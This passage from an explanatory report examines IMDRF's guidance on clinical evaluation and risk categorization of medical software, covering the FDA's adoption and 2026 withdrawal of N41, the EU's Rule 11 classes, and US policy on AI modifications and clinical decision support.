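The draft gives two other examples. In one, an algorithm detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a PPV of 65%, and IMDRF asks which population it is for. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the algorithm would have that PPV only if about 17% of the people tested had the condition. In the other, an algorithm identifies heart attacks with 90% accuracy, and IMDRF asks for its sensitivity and specificity. If 1% of the people tested were having a heart attack, a program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate but miss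 every heart attack.

### When evidence is missing

Under N41, a manufacturer that can't produce one of the three kinds of evidence can keep analyzing data, narrow the intended use to what the evidence supports, change the clinical association it is targeting, or change the software.

Narrowing the use is often the honest choice. If the skin-lesion program had been tested only on referred patients, its maker could restrict its use to those patients. But a manufacturer could also reword the intended use just to place the product in a lower category. The advice to keep analyzing data is vague because IMDRF doesn't specify whether the product can be sold in the meantime.

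### What changed between the draft and the final text

In the draft, the evidence a manufacturer needed depended on the software's category and on whether the software was diagnostic. The draft also classed much of the software that drives care, such as risk scores, as diagnostic.

| Software | 2016 draft | 2017 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Category I | Association and analytical validation | All three |
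| Category II, non-diagnostic | Association and analytical validation | All three |
| Category II, diagnostic | All three | All three |
| Categories III and IV, treatment or other non-diagnostic | Association and analytical validation | All three |
| Categories III and IV, diagnostic | All three | All three |

Under the draft, makers of novel software in categories I and II could also build evidence for the clinical association from real-world use. Makers of novel software in the higher categories were expected to establish the association through a literature search, existing experience or a dedicated study.

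The final text is stricter than the draft about the kinds of evidence required. In the draft's example, the maker of a program that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus, or ringing in the ears, had to show that the program produced the specified sounds and that those sounds were a well-known treatment. Under the final text, the maker also has to show that users get a meaningful benefit, although existing studies of the same use may be enough.

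The draft's line between diagnostic and other software was also hard to defend. IMDRF classed a program that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries as non-diagnostic, even though doctors would use it to assess coronary disease. The draft's rule didn't require clinical performance evidence for this category III program, but the example listed some.

The final text is much vaguer about how much evidence is needed. IMDRF expects scientific rigor to be proportionate to risk and the amount of evidence to depend on how well established the clinical association is, but it sets no level for any category. A category I symptom diary and a category IV stroke detector both need clinical validation, and N41 gives their makers little guidance on how much the two studies should differ.

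This was a retreat from the original aim. In March 2017, IMDRF still described the project as guidance on when clinical data may be needed, for new software and for modifications, based on the N12 categories. By September, the scope had become an approach to planning clinical evaluation. According to the chair's slides on the final text, the successive drafts received more than 2,200 comments, and IMDRF reports requests to simplify the document and to state that it was not a regulation. The group cut it from 45 pages to 29. No reason is given in the slides for removing the evidence levels, but those levels would have been the part most easily mistaken for legal requirements.

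### Independent review

The category still affects who should check the evidence. N41 calls independent review "more important" for software in categories III and IV. For some lower-risk software, IMDRF accepts that manufacturers may declare their own evidence appropriate, if local law allows it.

Unlike the final text, the draft also recommended review for category II software that drives care in a serious situation, and it said the reviewer should be "someone other than the SaMD manufacturer". In the final text, the reviewer of a category III or IV product may be a regulator, a third party acting for one, the editorial board of a scientific journal, or a "non-conflicted" expert inside the company who had no significant part in developing the software.

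The last option is hard to reconcile with IMDRF's description of a reviewer, who should have nothing to gain from the product. An employee who stays out of a project still works for the company that hopes to sell the result. The problem is worse at a firm like Parva, where almost everyone may depend on a single product.

Internal reviewers are cheaper and can see the code and the raw data, while a journal's reviewers may see only a manuscript. Internal reviewers could be quite good at finding design errors, which is one of the purposes IMDRF gives for the review, but they are poorly suited to managing bias, which is another. N41 also allows outside experts to review lower-risk products, so the two levels of review can be much the same in practice.

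### "Continuous learning" and software that learns

N41 encourages manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after release, which it calls "continuous learning". This evidence includes safety reports, user feedback, new research and performance data. IMDRF notes that the software can collect much of this data without any effort from users. If the evidence supports a new use, the manufacturer updates the clinical evaluation and writes a new definition statement, and the process repeats.

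The process can change a product's category. In the draft, IMDRF described software that first informs care in a serious situation, gathers data in use, and later claims to drive care or diagnose, which would move it from category I to II or III. In the final text, IMDRF cautioned that real-world data alone may not be enough to support such a change, and advised manufacturers to consider independent review again when the category changes.

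The name is misleading because, in N41, the manufacturer is the one who learns. IMDRF expressly distinguishes this from "machine learning software", meaning software that keeps training itself after release. Many AI products don't do that. If a manufacturer trains a model and locks it before sale, the three kinds of evidence apply much as they would to any other program.

Adaptive software is still SaMD and still needs a valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation, but N41 doesn't explain how to provide them. Evidence applies to the version the manufacturer tested. If a skin-lesion program retrained itself every night, a study from January might not describe the program patients were using in June, and copies in two hospitals could become different. N41 doesn't specify how much a program may change before it needs new evidence, or who should decide. The FDA later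 addressed part of this problem in separate rules for changes to AI devices.

In N23, IMDRF asks manufacturers to assess the risk of each change and to run regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything that worked before. A manufacturer could automate these tests and block any update that failed. But a fixed set of test images would gradually become less representative if the users or their cameras changed.

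Learning from use is also difficult because doctors mostly biopsy the lesions that look suspicious. The program would therefore receive reliable answers for many of the lesions it flagged but few of those it cleared. It could learn to raise fewer false alarms while getting little information about the cancers it missed. In a related example, the draft suggested following up patients whose lesions had not been removed. That advice would be particularly useful for adaptive software, but it isn't in the final text.

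## How regulators used the documents

The FDA published one of the four documents under its own name and used IMDRF's terms in its policies on AI and decision-support software. The EU turned IMDRF's risk categories into legal classes.

### The FDA's adoption of N41

In October 2016, the FDA published the draft of N41 for comment as its own draft guidance. According to Citeline's *Next Step In Global Convergence*, this was the agency's first attempt to adopt an IMDRF document wholesale. The FDA's web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* draws on two earlier IMDRF documents. It reproduces N12's table and summarizes N23's principles, which it describes as available for regulators to adopt within their own frameworks.

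Two industry groups warned that the draft of N41 might not suit American rules. Kinney reported in *Industry Groups Question the FDA Approach to Software as a Medical Device* that the trade association AdvaMed objected to terms with particular meanings in the EU or in FDA regulations. One was "clinical evaluation", which appears in the draft's title. In Europe the phrase usually suggests a formal report that a manufacturer prepares to support the marketing of a product, but it doesn't in the US. AdvaMed feared that regulators elsewhere would demand paperwork that IMDRF had never intended. By the time of Kinney's report, the FDA had logged 58 comments.

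In a December 2017 notice, the FDA adopted IMDRF's text as guidance and kept its title. The agency explained that the working group had revised the draft in response to comments. The guidance made no recommendations for specific regulatory situations, according to the notice, and did not "modify current regulatory expectations". The FDA said it would use the principles as an initial framework and consult the public before basing any regulatory approach on them.

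In the same notice, the FDA described N41 as its current thinking and said the document was meant to explain when clinical evaluation is appropriate, and what type, based on the software's risk. The final N41 no longer did this, because IMDRF had removed the evidence levels. An American manufacturer who read it in 2018 would have learned how regulators think about evidence in general, but not what to put in a submission.

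### The withdrawal in January 2026

The FDA withdrew the guidance in early January 2026. Akin Gump's law firm briefing, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), dates the withdrawal to 6 January and notes that the agency gave no reason at the time. A briefing from another law firm, Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), gives the date as 7 January.

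That week the FDA also loosened its policies on decision-support software and on general wellness products, such as fitness wearables. Sheppard Mullin treats all three actions as part of one deregulatory push and quotes FDA commissioner Marty Makary's remark that regulation needs to move "at Silicon Valley speed". McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, says the withdrawal seems to fit that trend but suggests the FDA may have been correcting an ill-advised "copy and paste" of someone else's text.

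The timing suggests that deregulation was the motive, but the guidance had changed no expectations, so withdrawing it could not have relieved companies of much burden. The copy-and-paste explanation fits AdvaMed's old complaint about foreign terms. It also fits the decision-support policy that the FDA reissued three weeks after the withdrawal. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, still lists N41 among the agency's "existing policies", with a link to IMDRF's website, and refers readers to N12 for risk categorization. The FDA may have wanted to stop publishing N41 as its own without rejecting the content, or someone may have left an old reference in place.

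N41 remains an IMDRF document. The FDA's withdrawal of its guidance did not change the US statute that defines medical devices and sets their requirements, and FDA guidance does not create legal duties. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement*, calls the withdrawal "a bit perplexing" but sees no significant gap overall, because other FDA guidance covers clinical studies of devices in general.

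Fitzgerald finds one case where the loss of N41 might matter. Under the new wellness policy, a product may display values that mimic clinical ones, such as blood glucose, only if its maker has validated them. The FDA suggests that the maker could support the values with its own testing or published literature, but doesn't explain how much evidence is enough. With N41, the maker would at least have had three questions to answer.

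### From categories to classes in the EU

Despite N12's caution about regulatory use, the EU wrote a version of the framework into law. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 assigns software to classes, which run from I through IIa and IIb to III:

- *Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment* is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
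- *Software that monitors physiological processes* is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- *All other software* is in class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, explains the rule in guidance known as MDCG 2019-11. According to MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), legislators introduced Rule 11 partly to mirror IMDRF's work. An annex matches the classes to N12's categories, shown here in brackets:

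| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | Class III (IV) | Class IIb (III) | Class IIa (II) |
| Drives care | Class IIb (III) | Class IIa (II) | Class IIa (I) |
| Informs care | Class IIa (II) | Class IIa (I) | Class IIa (I) |

The European Commission announced a revision of the guidance on 17 June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). A working draft of that revision, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), leaves every cell of the table unchanged. Sobande reports in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) that the published version made no substantive changes, though it refined the scope to include AI.

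Six of the table's nine cells are in class IIa and none is in class I, so categories I and II fall into the same class. This matters most for category I, because manufacturers in the EU generally need certification from an outside body starting at class IIa, whereas N41 would have let some makers of lower-risk software vouch for their own evidence. For instance, the table puts IMDRF's asthma symptom diary, a category I product, in class IIa if a doctor is meant to use it in deciding on treatment.

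Little software falls in class I because Rule 11 puts any software that informs a diagnostic or therapeutic decision in class IIa or higher, and MDCG considers that description characteristic of all medical device software. MDCG's example of class I software is an app that helps users conceive by calculating their fertile days from body temperature and menstruation dates. The 2025 draft adds an app that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders.

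### Where the table and the rule diverge

The table is less strict than Rule 11 for software that informs care in dangerous situations. The part of Rule 11 on diagnosis and treatment assigns the higher classes based only on how much harm a decision may cause. Unlike N12, its wording does not treat software more leniently for playing a minor role in the decision.

In one of its examples, MDCG places a program that lists and ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation in class IIa, because the program only informs care, even though cancer is a critical disease. Read literally, Rule 11 could put the program in class III, since a poor choice of chemotherapy may cause death. MDCG narrows the rule by reserving the higher classes for cases where incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to have such an impact. This is a sensible way to keep almost everything in oncology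 out of class III, but the interpretation isn't binding. MDCG describes the table as illustrative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can issue binding interpretations of the regulation.

MDCG also applies the categories differently from IMDRF. Its guidance places an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician in category III, and so in class IIb, if the information is meant to guide diagnosis. IMDRF placed software that detects a fast heart rate in elderly patients and alerts their caregivers in category I. The recipients and purposes differ somewhat, but that hardly explains a gap of two categories between such similar products.

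The EU departed further from N10's definition, which excludes software that drives a hardware medical device. The EU's term, "medical device software", covers any software with a medical purpose of its own, even if it also drives hardware. MDCG expressly includes a program that measures blood glucose, calculates the insulin dose and operates the pump.

Software that controls hardware cannot have a lower class than that hardware, but it can have a higher one. For example, a program that controls a laser scanner and analyzes its images for melanoma is in class III, although the scanner alone is in class IIa. The program's class is higher because it diagnoses cancer and the strictest applicable rule prevails. Some rules unrelated to N12 can also decide the class. If software adapts a patient's treatment for depression using its own diagnostic feedback, a rule for closed-loop systems puts it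 in class III. If a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the software's output, MDCG puts the software in class IIa.

### IMDRF's terms in US policy on AI

American law already had its own device classes, so the FDA used N12 mainly for its vocabulary. The most thorough example is the agency's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It addresses how much a program may change itself before it needs a new review, a question N41 left open.

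The FDA proposed letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the original product. One part would describe how the software might change, and the other would set out how the manufacturer would retrain, test and release each new version. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make changes within it and would only have to keep a record of them. A change outside the plan could lead to a focused review of a revised plan if the intended use stayed the same, or to a new application if the intended use changed.

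To sort the changes, the FDA drew on IMDRF's concepts:

- *Changes in performance* affect how well the software works, analytically or clinically. An example is retraining a program to detect more breast lesions.
- *Changes in inputs* affect the data the software uses and their clinical association with the output, for instance when a program that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat begins to use blood-oxygen readings.
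- *Changes in intended use* affect the significance of the output or the healthcare situation, such as a move from aiding a diagnosis to making one.

The paper's hypothetical examples show where the limits might fall.

| Software | Change allowed under the plan | Change that may need new FDA review |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms with the same sensitivity | Predicting instability 15 minutes ahead |
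| Skin-lesion app for dermatologists | Use on two more smartphones | A version for patients |
| Detection of misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Alerting nurses as well as radiologists in high-confidence cases | Detecting pneumonia |

The feeding-tube example is the most permissive. The FDA counts the alert to nurses as a change related to intended use but still allows it without further review, because the manufacturer had planned the change and specified the performance the software must reach before the alert is added. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer discovered the predictive ability by accident after retraining, so the agreed tests did not cover it.

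N12's categories have a modest role in the framework, which would apply only to products that already need FDA review before sale. The American device classes determine which products need that review, and N12's categories help to describe how much a product has changed. For example, a program for managing scar healing could not become a diagnostic tool for melanoma under its plan, because the healthcare situation would go from non-serious to critical.

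The FDA had trouble applying N12's terms "critical" and "serious" consistently. It calls diagnosing melanoma "critical" but places a skin-lesion app in a "serious" situation, although dermatologists would use the app to label lesions as benign or malignant. Under N12's table, the app is therefore in category II, whereas IMDRF placed its own aid to diagnosing skin lesions in category III.

The paper also gave N41 a larger role than the 2017 notice had suggested. The FDA wrote that it expects AI software, like all SaMD, to have analytical and clinical validation as N41 describes them. It also called for separating training, tuning and test data, restoring a precaution that IMDRF had cut from the final N41. IMDRF's principles for good machine learning practice, published in January 2025, also include keeping training data independent of test data.

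The FDA had cautioned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve plans for changes to devices. The agency's December 2024 guidance kept the basic idea but applied it to AI in device software generally, including software inside hardware.

### Why the categories dropped out of decision-support policy

The FDA tried to give N12 a more decisive role in its policy on clinical decision support, software that helps professionals or patients make decisions about care. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains that, under the 2019 draft, the agency would not have enforced device requirements for software that only informed care in non-serious situations. In practice, this would have exempted part of N12's category I.

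The FDA abandoned this approach in its final guidance of 2022. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had deleted a five-page section on IMDRF's framework and kept N12 only as a source of additional information. The January 2026 version also cites N12 only as a source of additional information.

N12 was a poor fit because the underlying statute uses different criteria. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. First, it must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose reading. Second, it must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. Third, it must support recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

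N12's two factors do not account for the type of input or the user's ability to check the reasoning, so the results can differ sharply. Software that measures a structure on a medical image fails the first condition, however minor the patient's problem. But FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant, provided it relies on patient characteristics and published evidence and a professional reviews the result. Under N12, that program would fall in at least category II if the situation is critical.

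Some of IMDRF's concerns remain in the FDA's policy. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision is still a device because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. For example, the FDA enforces its requirements for a program that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours, but may not for one that predicts them over a longer period. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is also still a device, which is stricter than N12's caution about lay users.

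The 2026 changes made the lack of an evidence test more noticeable. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the 2022 guidance treated software that produced a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The new version drops that statement and gives several risk scores as examples of products the FDA does not plan to regulate actively. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.
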